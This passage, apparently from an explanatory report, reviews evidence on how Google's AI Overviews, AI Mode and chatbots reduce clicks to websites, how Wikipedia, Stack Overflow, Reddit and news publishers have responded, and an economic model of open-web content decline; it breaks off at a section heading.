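Publishers had made much the same complaint about Google News. Spain then passed a law that would have made Google pay for the extracts it showed, and Google closed the Spanish edition in December 2014. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2020) describes how an aggregator brings newspapers some readers who would not have found them, but keeps others who would have gone to the papers directly. After the closure, daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%, so Google News had been bringing in more readers than it kept.

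Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, reached a similar figure from the browsing records of more than 100,000 people in Spain. They matched Google News users with non-users who read the same kinds of news after the closure, then compared what the two groups had read before it. Losing Google News cut page views at publishers' own sites by about 10%. Small publishers bore most of the loss, while large ones lost article views but gained front-page views. People read less breaking news and fewer stories that their favourite papers had not covered, which suggests that Google News had mainly helped them find stories.

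AI Overviews could have worked the same way, since they contain links and might encourage people to search more often. But readers can also get what they need from the summary without visiting a website.

### Hiding the overviews

Browsing records like those in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* can't establish how much traffic overviews take from websites, because Google decides which searches get an overview. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by randomly assigning which people would see overviews.

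The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop and paid them to keep an extension in Chrome for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, the extension only recorded what they did. For another 374, it removed every overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In both groups, over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

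The main comparison covers 70,132 searches by the first two groups. The extension recorded whether Google had tried to show an overview, even when the extension hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches for which Google produced an overview** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
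| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| **Searches for which it did not** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Where an overview appeared, people made 38% fewer organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to other sites). This figure includes clicks on links inside the overview, which made up only about 8% of all clicks, as Agarwal and Sen later reported. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches where the extension had no overview to hide, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Clicks on ads did not change, though there were too few to detect a small effect.

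All of the loss came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, which made up more than 80% of the affected searches. On these searches, clicks on the first ordinary result fell by almost half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Moving overviews down the page might restore publishers' traffic, but only an experiment that varied the position at random could show this. Google chooses the position, and it may put overviews lower when people search for a particular website.

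An overview removed about 0.32 clicks per search among people over 37, compared with 0.18 among younger people. The reduction was also larger among people who felt comfortable using AI tools.

Agarwal and Sen revised their paper in June 2026, and the figures changed slightly. PPC Land reports that in the revised version, clicks fell 39.8%, from 0.62 per search to 0.37. The revision also separates searches by purpose. Overviews clearly reduced clicks in searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no clear effect when people wanted to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had far fewer of these searches to study.

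People might learn to scroll past overviews if they had more than two weeks to get used to them. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, hiding overviews from people who had been seeing them and restoring them for the others. The results were similar among the roughly 60% of participants who had kept the extension. This makes it less likely that the original groups differed by chance, but it is little evidence about habits that take years to form. The experiment also left out phones, where the loss could well be larger because an overview fills more of a small screen.

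The AI Mode group clicked on even fewer websites, 0.36 per search compared with 0.52 for the group with ordinary Google. Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, so clicks per question were lower still. However, many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it. Those who stayed may have needed other websites least, so the effect of AI Mode is uncertain.

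### What satisfaction ratings can miss

At the end of the study, both main groups rated Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and ease of finding things. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic "without delivering measurable improvements in user experience".

Agarwal told Seufert that the survey could have missed gains in convenience that were too small for people to remember. People who still had overviews did an average of 98 searches in the two weeks, about 41 of them with an overview. If each overview saved 20 seconds, an invented but reasonable figure, they would have saved about 14 minutes in all. That is a real benefit, but two weeks later few people would remember the search engine as better because of it.

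Ratings are even less reliable as a guide to accuracy, since people can be just as confident after reading a wrong overview, as in the experiment by Bink's team. Overviews could therefore harm or help readers without changing the ratings.

The survey could still detect a large change, since people in AI Mode gave Google only 2.9 for overall satisfaction, even though the unhappiest had probably already left. It is fair to conclude that overviews made no large difference to how people felt about searching. Researchers would need to time people on real tasks and check their answers to find out whether overviews helped.

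### From one search to all of Google's traffic

The overall loss of clicks is much smaller than the 38% loss on affected searches, because most searches in the experiment had no overview. The April draft reports overviews on 42% of searches. In every 100 searches, the 42 with an overview produce about 16 clicks, at 0.38 each, and the other 58 produce about 36.5, at 0.63 each, for a total of 52.5. Without overviews, the 42 would have produced 25.6 clicks, for a total of about 62. Overviews therefore reduce organic clicks from Google by about 16%.

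The draft has two other checks on this result. Across all searches, people with overviews made 0.52 clicks per search and people without them made 0.64, a fall of 19%. Among people who stayed to the end of the two weeks, those with overviews averaged 51.4 clicks each and those without averaged 60.1, a fall of about 15%. The three results differ because the group without overviews also clicked slightly more on unaffected searches and did slightly fewer searches. Chance could explain both of these differences between the groups.

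Google argues that AI features lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase, but their estimate is compatible with anything from about 12 fewer searches per person over two weeks to 22 more. Clicks per person is a more informative measure because it includes clicks from any extra searches. On searches with an overview, it fell from 23.5 to 16.

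If Google showed overviews on 60% of searches instead of 42%, the same arithmetic would give an overall loss of about 22%, assuming the newly covered searches resemble those that already have overviews. They may not, because Google already covers many of the searches that ask for information. If it extends overviews to searches for a shop or a login page, each new overview will probably take less traffic from publishers.

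These percentages apply only to clicks from Google on desktop computers, which are just part of most sites' traffic. If a site gets half its visitors from Google and those clicks fall by 16%, it would lose about 8% of its visitors overall. Losses will also differ between sites. A site that explains medical symptoms depends on searches that overviews answer, while people often reach a newspaper by typing its name.

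A results page without overviews may also be the wrong comparison. Seufert says people at Google have defended overviews to him by asking what else they could have done when ChatGPT was threatening their business. If Google had kept its old results page, some users might have left for chatbots, and publishers would have lost those clicks anyway. A two-week experiment on people who already use Google can't measure that loss.

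### Wikipedia in English, German and French

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied a single publisher, Wikipedia, over a longer period. Google made overviews a standard part of American search in May 2024 but did not bring them to Germany or France that year. English Wikipedia has many American readers, and most of its popular articles also exist in German and French. If overviews take readers away, visits to the English articles should fall relative to visits to the German and French versions.

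The October 2026 version of the paper uses Wikipedia's public records of how readers reached each article from December 2023 to December 2024. It covers about 500,000 English articles with a German counterpart and 531,000 with a French one. After May 2024, visits to the English articles from search engines fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions and by 4.82% relative to the French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. They calculate that the same loss would cut a commercial site's advertising revenue by $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

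The February version of the same paper put the loss at about 15%, a figure other papers still repeat. It counted all page views, not just visits from search engines, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Most importantly, it compared the number of views lost rather than the percentage lost.

That choice matters because the English articles had nearly ten times as many readers. In the February version, their average fell from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242, while the average for other languages fell by only about 21 views from 153. The difference of 221 views is 15% of the earlier English average. In percentage terms, however, the English articles lost 17% of their views and the others lost 14%. Comparing those percentages would have put the effect of overviews at only about 4%, by a rough calculation. Much of the 15% probably came from a general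 decline in Wikipedia reading across all languages, so the October figure is the better one.

Even the October estimate depends on the comparison. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared against the Japanese edition instead of the German or French one, and ended the data in July 2024, they found a fall of 16.5%. They treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese edition has a different kind of audience. They also tested whether the result would hold if traffic to the different editions had diverged for other reasons. The evidence for a loss holds if the divergence each month was no more than 40% of the largest monthly change before the launch for German, or 35% for French. Beyond that, the data no longer rule out zero loss.

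Agarwal and Sen's 38% is compatible with Wikipedia's 5% because it measures the loss only on searches that showed an overview. Wikipedia's figure is an average over all of English Wikipedia's search visitors, most of whom may not have seen one. Suppose that 40% of those visitors were American and that 30% of their searches produced an overview. A 40% loss on those searches would reduce Wikipedia's total search traffic by 4.8%. The American and overview shares are invented, but the example shows how a large effect on each affected search can be a small effect overall.

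The Wikipedia figure probably also understates the present loss. It comes from 2024, when overviews were less common, and it leaves out the further articles visitors would have opened by following links. Such links account for about 40% of Wikipedia's traffic, though nobody knows how much of that begins with a search.

### Do chatbot users visit fewer websites?

Fewer clicks from search need not mean less use of the web, because a person who loses interest in one page may spend the time on another. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Beyond Search*. They identified 4,394 Americans who began using chatbots regularly between August 2023 and January 2024. In the 12 weeks after they started, these people visited more distinct websites per week than before.

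Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 volunteers in a study that began in 2025. Chatbot users visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine, and about six in sessions with only a chatbot. Sessions with an AI Overview also included visits to more websites than those without one.

These comparisons don't show that AI sends people to more websites. Someone planning a holiday may turn to a chatbot because the task is complicated, and would have visited many sites without it. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this. The result for overviews has a further problem, because a person who does ten searches in a session has more chances to see an overview than a person who does one, and will probably visit more websites too. The researchers adjusted for the length of the session, which reduced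 the gap from about five sites to between 1.7 and 2.6, but they didn't adjust for the number of searches. The extra sites may also have nothing to do with the original question. A medical publisher gains nothing if a reader gets her answer from an overview and then visits shopping sites.

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from similar data. They followed 2,041 American households that started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. The households' searching fell gradually, and from about 20 weeks after they started, it was more than 20% below its earlier level. Smaller websites lost a good deal of traffic, while the most visited ones lost none.

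Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Gholami and colleagues stopped after 12 weeks, and Padilla and colleagues found that searching took longer than that to drop fully. The teams also counted different things, and a person can visit more sites while visiting most of them less often. Chatbots seldom gave links in 2023, and those that now do may send some visitors back to websites. If smaller sites have kept losing traffic, though, chatbots have had the opposite effect to Google News, which helped small publishers most.

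### What publishers and marketing firms report

Publishers know how many visitors they have lost, but not why. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, covering eight weeks in mid-2025. The median member had 10% fewer visits from Google search than a year earlier, and twice as many members reported a fall as a gain.

The 10% decline is not far from the 16% calculated from the experiment, but it includes changes in traffic that overviews didn't cause. Visits can also fall because the news is less interesting than it was a year ago, because Google has changed its rankings, or because readers have moved to video. Some of these changes may also have hidden part of the loss from overviews. And because the 10% is a median, it doesn't show how much the worst-hit publishers lost, who are the most likely to make their figures public.

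The main problem with figures from individual companies is that the companies choose which ones to release. A publisher that is suing Google or asking a regulator for help has a good reason to release its worst numbers, while one whose traffic is growing has little reason to release any. Publishers also choose which pages to report on, so one can truthfully report a huge fall in the share of people who click on its result for one kind of search while its total traffic hardly changes.

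Marketing firms have larger datasets but face similar difficulties. PPC Land reports that Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, put the loss of clicks for the top-ranked page at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026. Both figures are for the top result, which overviews hurt most. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the first result also lost about half its clicks when an overview appeared above it.

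Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that, across 42 client organisations, the rate of organic clicks on searches with overviews fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. The rate of clicks on advertisements for the same searches fell by 68%, but the randomised experiment found no effect on advertisements. The experiment may have been too small to detect one. Or something else, such as a change in which searches got overviews, may have been reducing clicks of every kind, in which case overviews did not cause all of the 61% fall.

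### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Google disputes much of this evidence. According to PPC Land, Google accused the Pew study of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", and Nick Fox, a Google vice president, has said that "the web is thriving". Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, has also argued that people who click after reading an overview know better what they want, stay longer and are more likely to buy something.

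This could be true. Without an overview, a reader might open three pages, leave two of them within seconds and read the third. If the overview prevents only the two useless visits, publishers lose very little. But to make up for the whole loss in the experiment, each remaining click would have to be worth about 60% more than the average click without overviews, because there were only 0.38 clicks with overviews for every 0.61 without them.

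In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen looked for signs that overviews mainly prevent useless visits. They measured how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything there, and how long they stayed. If overviews had this effect, the remaining visits should have scored better on these measures than visits in the group without overviews. The two groups did not differ clearly on any of the three.

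This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that publishers have lost only worthless clicks, but it doesn't fully refute Google's claim. The researchers couldn't see whether visitors bought anything or subscribed. Sen also told Seufert that Google may have measured something else or found an effect in a much larger sample. If Reid meant only people who click a link inside an overview, the experiment included too few of them to test this well. Google could settle the matter by publishing the results of its own experiments. It can hide overviews from millions of people at random, and Agarwal assumes it already has.

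## Do websites that lose readers produce less, or close themselves off?

Lost clicks weaken the web as a source of information only if websites respond by publishing less, closing down or shutting AI companies out. Researchers know much less about these responses than about the lost clicks. Sites are also likely to respond differently, since a newspaper that loses readers loses money, while a volunteer site loses possible contributors.

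### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

New questions have almost stopped on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found in 2024 that questions had fallen by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports that the site received 109,120 questions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and only 969 in September 2026.

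ChatGPT did not start the decline, as the yearly totals in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) show.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |

Questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, or about 8% a year. Many newcomers found the site unwelcoming. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met an obstacle such as a closed question or no reply. But if the 8% annual decline had continued, programmers would have asked about a million questions in 2025 instead of 109,000. Chatbots are the most likely reason for most of that difference. The true fall is probably a little steeper than these figures show, because the counts leave out deleted questions and people have had longer to delete the old ones.

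This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce contributions to a source, but much weaker evidence that losing readers does. Programmers who could ask a chatbot no longer needed to post a question, so Stack Overflow lost writers directly. The counts don't show how many people still read its old answers.

The people who answer questions may be leaving too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which Kenny Ching tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months. Those with the highest reputations on the site were disproportionately likely to withdraw. It is hard to tell whether AI drew them away or whether they left because there were fewer questions to answer.

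### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia is a better test of whether losing readers reduces contributions, because its editors usually start as readers. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that after ChatGPT's launch, the popular, recently created articles that most resembled ChatGPT's writing lost more views than other popular, recent articles. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker.

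That study compared two kinds of Wikipedia articles, so it could miss a general loss of volunteers. An editor who quits Wikipedia stops working on both kinds, and the gap between them stays the same.

A loss of volunteers would also take years to become visible. Suppose a site has 1,000 editors, and each year 200 leave and 200 readers replace them. If the site loses 5% of its readers and therefore recruits 5% fewer editors, 190 people will join each year instead of 200. After a year it will have 990 editors, a drop of only 1%, and if a fifth continue to leave each year, the number will gradually fall to about 950. A fall in views can therefore be clear long before any fall in editing. English Wikipedia's loss of about 5% of its search visits in 2024 could have started such a decline without anyone noticing yet.

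### Why Reddit gained commenters

Reddit, a discussion site made up of many separate communities, did not decline as Stack Overflow did. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Burtch, Lee and Chen, who found no comparable decline there after ChatGPT and credited the stronger social ties among Reddit's users. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) also found no decline when it compared 26 information-seeking communities with 90 hobby communities of similar size, over the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. To check whether machine-written posts were hiding a fall in human ones, the researchers ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts. They found too few machine-written posts to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies had reported.

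AI Overviews may even have helped Reddit. Zhang and colleagues followed 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. They used adult communities as a comparison group because Google lists these in its ordinary results but keeps them out of overviews. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, comments in the general communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting by 12.4%.

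The researchers found no clear change in the number of new posts, which start the discussions. Comments range from jokes to careful first-hand answers, so the amount of useful material may not have grown by 12% just because the number of comments did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the kind of content on Reddit. A summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, but someone wondering what it is like to live in Paris may read the summary and then want the whole discussion. Communities built on opinions and experiences did gain more, about 17 extra comments a day compared with about 8 in factual communities. Some of that gap may come from differences in community size, since the figures are comment counts, not percentages.

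Most of the gain disappeared after Google's August 2025 worldwide launch of AI Mode, which offers a conversation instead of a fixed summary. The experience-based communities' advantage over the adult ones fell from about 17 extra comments a day to under 5, and the factual communities' advantage fell from about 8 to 5. The data cover only four months after the launch, but the 12% figure already looks out of date.

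General and adult communities might also have diverged for reasons unrelated to AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* repeated its analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found that different types of community were already diverging, at rates comparable to every published estimate of AI's effect.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such drift and found that comments did not diverge around Reddit's licensing deal with Google, a March 2024 change to Google's rankings, or Reddit's stock market listing. But each test covered only the 30 days before and after the event, so it could miss a benefit that built up slowly. Their result for comments also holds only if later drift was no more than 30% of the largest shift before the launch. Overviews probably brought Reddit some new commenters, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

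Other sites can't count on the same benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that Reddit rarely ranks near the top of ordinary results but, following its data-sharing agreement with Google, is among the sites that overviews cite most often. So overviews put Reddit in front of people who might not have seen it. Wikipedia already ranked near the top and had less to gain.

Reddit also earns money by licensing its archive, which PPC Land reports brought in $36 million in one quarter, alongside $549 million from advertising. None of this money pays people to comment, but it gives the company a reason to keep its pages open. But its executives have been weighing whether supplying Google is still worthwhile as visits from search decline. A small forum with few citations and no licensing contract has less reason to keep its pages open.

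### Staff cuts and closures

Commercial publishers have reported much larger losses. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company then cut 21% of its staff.

AI Overviews didn't exist for the first 25 of those 36 months, until May 2024. If traffic had fallen at a steady rate throughout, Business Insider would have lost 43% of it before the first overview appeared. The decline may not have been steady, and overviews may have made the last year much worse, but they can't account for the whole 55%. Cutting 21% of staff also doesn't mean 21% less reporting, because the figure covers the whole company and some of the journalists may have found work elsewhere.

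Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, and the review attributes the sales to the "decimation of search traffic". A sale is weaker evidence of lost journalism than a closure, because the new owner may keep publishing.

Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. Because revenue depends on both the number of visitors and what advertisers pay, an outsider would need to see the site's advertising rates and its visits from Google before and after May 2024 to check the claim.

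The Planet D, a travel blog, comes closest to the sequence that publishers fear. It lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after overviews launched, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Xu and colleagues put the loss at 90% and say that the blog then shut down. The two figures may refer to different dates. Overviews could plausibly have caused the loss, because a travel blog depends heavily on questions that they can answer. But Google also made a major change to its rankings in August 2024, so the timing alone doesn't show whether overviews were the cause.

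Other closures are also hard to interpret. Bauer Media Group announced that it would close its German digital subsidiary in September 2026, cutting 160 jobs, but clicks lost to overviews were only one of three pressures it named. Bloomberg found that at least three businesses Google had invited to a meeting for website creators in October 2024 had since shut down. Small websites often fail, so that number means little unless we know how many businesses were invited and how many would normally have closed.

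These cases show that some publishers are in serious trouble and that their owners blame AI. They don't show how much less the web now produces, because people hear about the sites that close and seldom about those that carry on. To find out, researchers would need to choose a large group of sites in advance, measure how much each depended on searches that now show AI overviews, and count its articles and staff over several years.

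### What large news sites published

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) came closer to such a study. It tracked the page design of 30 large news sites, including CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, and compared it with that of 100 leading retail sites.

After ChatGPT's launch, the news sites did not start publishing more text. The parts of their pages coded as articles fell by 31% relative to the retailers, though this fall was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Interactive elements such as buttons and forms rose by 68%, and components for advertising and tracking by 50%. Zhao and Berman suggest that publishers were turning to formats that chatbots can't easily copy. Publishers may also have added advertising to earn more from each remaining visitor.

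The number of page parts coded as articles is a poor measure of how many stories a newspaper publishes, since a redesign can suddenly change it. The researchers also counted the distinct web addresses that the Internet Archive had recorded for each site. The number of addresses for text pages fell moderately, while the number for images rose.

Publishers' job advertisements for writers and editors declined more slowly than their advertisements for other jobs. But advertisements measure only whom a company hopes to hire, and a newspaper can advertise for a few reporters while dismissing many more.

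Zhao and Berman focused their comparison on the period before AI overviews could have had much effect. They found that visits from search held roughly steady until May 2024 and fell afterwards. Their results are therefore better evidence of how publishers prepared for AI than of how they coped with losing search visitors.

### Which sites block AI crawlers

A publisher can also keep producing but withdraw its work from AI companies, usually by adding a few lines to robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may copy. Crawlers can ignore these instructions.

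News sites began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. Zhao and Berman counted the sites that did, and *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) cites figures for the wider web.

| Sites | Share restricting AI crawlers |
|---|---|
| 30 large news sites | about 75% |
| 500 largest news sites | under 60% |
| 1,000 most popular sites of all kinds | about 25% |
| One million most popular sites | about 10% |
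| Leading retailers | under 10% |

The counts come from different dates and cover different crawlers, but they clearly show that news sites restrict AI crawlers more often than retailers do. A retailer is happy for a chatbot to describe its shoes because it still sells the shoes, whereas a newspaper's product is the text that the chatbot summarises. Peyronnet also reports that restrictions are most common among high-quality media. These publishers can more easily do without AI companies because they have subscribers or can sell licences.

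Blocking may soon depend less on each publisher's own decision. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites, plans to block crawlers that Google uses for both search and AI. Starting in September 2026, the block would apply by default to customers whose sites carry advertising. Many small sites that had never considered blocking AI would then be closed to it.

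### What happened to publishers that blocked

Large publishers seem to have gained no readers by blocking AI crawlers, and may have lost some. Zhao and Berman followed 30 news sites, 24 of which eventually blocked at least one AI crawler. They compared each of these with sites that had not yet blocked any. In three separate sets of traffic data, weekly visits over the six weeks after blocking were about 7% lower than the comparison would predict. One set came from a panel of real households, so the drop probably did not come only from the loss of crawler visits.

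The evidence is weaker than the agreement between the three figures suggests. Only one of them was statistically significant. After about 20 weeks the loss was no longer distinguishable from zero, and news sites ranked between 101st and 500th showed no loss.

It is also hard to see how blocking could have reduced visits so quickly. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler does not remove a newspaper from models that have already learned from its pages, and chatbots sent publishers few visitors in 2023 anyway.

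The researchers looked for other explanations for the drop. Falling traffic did not predict which sites would block, and randomly assigned false blocking dates produced no similar drop. Nineteen of the 24 sites had made no other changes to robots.txt, but a newspaper can put more articles behind a paywall without changing that file. Only six sites never blocked, so there were few to compare against. The 7% drop is a reason for a large publisher to be cautious, but it is not good evidence that a small one will lose readers by blocking.

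The result also doesn't show what a publisher would lose by leaving AI Overviews. None of the 24 sites changed its rules for Google's search crawler when it blocked the other crawlers, so they all stayed in Google's results.

### Do AI answers get worse when publishers leave?

If the best publishers are the most likely to withdraw, AI systems will have poorer material. Peyronnet cites a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, who found that leaving out sites that object to crawlers did not harm a model's general knowledge, but that leaving out major publishers harmed its knowledge of specialised subjects. This makes sense, because thousands of pages give the boiling point of water, while a finding about a rare disease may appear in only a few journals.

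That study covers what models learn in training. A missing publisher could matter more for a summary of today's news, which depends on newly fetched pages. Chatbots in the Stanford news test made most of their mistakes when they failed to find the right BBC article, but the test did not measure how often blocking caused that failure.

Google's new opt-out allows a more direct test. Researchers could collect overviews for the same questions before and after a major publisher leaves and see whether the answers become less accurate. They would also need to track questions for which the overviews had never cited that publisher, because Google changes its model during the same months and that could affect accuracy too.

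### Is a lost page a lost source?

Many pages could disappear without any loss of information. Dozens of health sites give parents much the same advice about a bump on the head, and most of it comes from a few medical bodies. If half of those sites closed, an AI summary could still draw on the original guidance.

Stack Overflow seemed at first to be losing mainly routine questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li of about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. They classed a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while other questions fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month. Programmers were apparently asking ChatGPT about routine problems and still posting unusual ones on the site.

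That division did not last. Sharma and Li's figures imply that before ChatGPT, the site received about 43,000 questions a month on new combinations. In September 2026 it received 969 questions of every kind. Even if all of those were on new combinations, such questions have also fallen by about 98%.

Stack Overflow's head of community argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach the site's knowledge with the loss of that knowledge, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But it will be less useful for software that comes out next year, and when a programmer solves a problem in a private chat, nobody else can find the solution.

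So far programmers do not seem to have suffered much. PPC Land cites a survey in which 84% of respondents used AI tools for development, up from 76% a year earlier. Programmers probably would not adopt these tools so widely if the answers were getting noticeably worse. But programming may be unusually easy to sustain without a public forum, because new tools come with manuals and an AI system can run code to see whether it works.

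Much other information has no such substitute. If no reporter attends a court hearing, a model can't reconstruct the evidence from older articles. Someone has to buy and test 20 child car seats before readers can find out from a summary which is safest, and a patient has to write about recovering from an operation before anyone else can learn from the experience. The Planet D's hotel recommendations might remain on other travel sites, but only someone who goes back will know that a hotel has since changed hands.

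The two kinds of page often depend on each other. Sharma points out that routine questions generate most of Stack Overflow's traffic, and the people who come with those questions may stay to answer harder ones. Similarly, a local newspaper may earn advertising money from a page listing the town pool's opening hours. A summary can replace that page without loss to the reader, but the page may have helped pay for the reporter who goes to the meeting where the council decides to close the pool.

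## Could the loss of sources feed on itself?

If that newspaper lets its council reporter go, next year's summaries of local politics will have less to draw on. Publishers fear a feedback loop in which summaries take visitors from sources, the sources publish less or close, and later summaries get worse. Nobody has yet observed the whole loop. The case for it rests on economic models, whose predictions range from collapse to a smaller web to a better one.

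### The open web as a fishery

In August 2026, Peyronnet published a model that treats the pages open to crawlers much as economists treat a fishery. A fish stock recovers if the boats leave enough fish to breed. Web pages lose value as they go out of date, and publishers use the money they earn from visitors to replace them. A search engine can reduce that money by keeping the visitors for itself, even though it leaves the existing pages in place.

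Peyronnet uses e for the share of a page's value that the engine keeps. It ranges from 0, where all the value goes back to the page through visits, to 1, where the engine answers everything itself and the publisher gets nothing. As e rises, publishers who let crawlers in earn less and so produce less, and eventually some block the crawlers. Publishers also move from lasting articles to live data, feeds and interactive tools, which are harder to summarise but go out of date sooner.

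### Why the best publishers leave first

Each publisher has a quality θ between 0 and 1. If it stays open it earns r(1−e)θ, where r is the revenue that full search traffic brings per unit of quality. If it closes it earns ωθ − κ. Here ω is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is a fixed cost of closing. A publisher therefore stays open if

r(1 − e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ.

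Suppose r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, and the engine keeps 70% of the value. The best publisher (θ = 1) would earn 0.3 by staying open and 0.4 by closing, so it closes. A middling one (θ = 0.5) would earn 0.15 by staying open and 0.10 by closing, so it stays open. Closing costs both the same, but the better publisher gains more from subscribers.

With these numbers, no publisher leaves until e passes 0.6. Once e passes 0.4, subscriptions earn more than search per unit of quality, but up to 0.6 the difference is too small to cover the cost of closing. Publishers can therefore lose a great deal of revenue before any of them leaves, so few departures don't necessarily mean the web is healthy.

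Peyronnet argues that closing a site to AI crawlers hurts it, relying on Zhao and Berman's finding that visits fell at large news sites that blocked the crawlers. That finding is uncertain.

### Where renewal stops

Let N be the volume of usable content on the open web, as a share of the most that readers' attention and the supply of topics could support. In Peyronnet's model it changes each year by

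n(e) × N × (1 − N) − λ(e) × N.

The first part is new content, where the rate n(e) is the total revenue of the open publishers multiplied by π, the content they produce per unit of revenue. The second part is ageing, where λ(e) is the share of value that goes out of date in a year. The two parts balance when N = 1 − λ/n. If λ is equal to or greater than n, no positive volume can last. The threshold is the value of e at which n and λ are equal. It always exists if the web could sustain itself without summaries, because n falls to zero at e = 1 and λ does not.

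The values in this example are illustrative, since nobody has estimated the real ones. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and r, ω and κ are as above. π is 0.4, and the ageing rate is 0.04 + 0.02e a year. At e = 0 the average quality is 0.5, so n is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the lasting volume is 1 − 0.04/0.2, or 80% of capacity.

| Share kept by the engine (e) | Publishers still open | Renewal rate | Ageing rate | Lasting volume |
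|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.040 | 80% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0.140 | 0.046 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 0.080 | 0.052 | 35% |
| 0.62 | 91% | 0.063 | 0.052 | 17% |
| 0.64 | 83% | 0.050 | 0.053 | none |

The web's volume falls by 13 points over the first 30 points of e and by 35 over the last four. The threshold is about 0.635, when only 15% of publishers have left. Lost revenue alone would put it at 0.80. Faster ageing lowers it to 0.73, and the departure of the best publishers lowers it to about 0.635.

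"Collapse" here means that only the open web disappears, because publishers who close to crawlers still write for their subscribers. The decline would also be slow. At e = 0.64, the volume would take about 23 years to fall from 80% to 40%. The damage is reversible in this model, because any remaining volume grows back once e falls below the threshold.

The current value of e is hard to estimate because Peyronnet combines lost visits, lost revenue and the pressure publishers feel in one number. The overall loss of Google clicks calculated from Agarwal and Sen's experiment is 16%. If e were 0.16, the lasting volume in the example would be 74% instead of 80%. Peyronnet cites Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's older, higher estimate of Wikipedia's losses.

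Chatbots may keep much more of the traffic. Shi (2026) reports in *Answering Without Referring* that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions come with a visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a session isn't the same as a query and people use the two services for different tasks. If they were, a reader who moved from Google to ChatGPT would make about 83% fewer visits to other websites, a loss far beyond the example's threshold.

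### Short-sighted engines and rival engines

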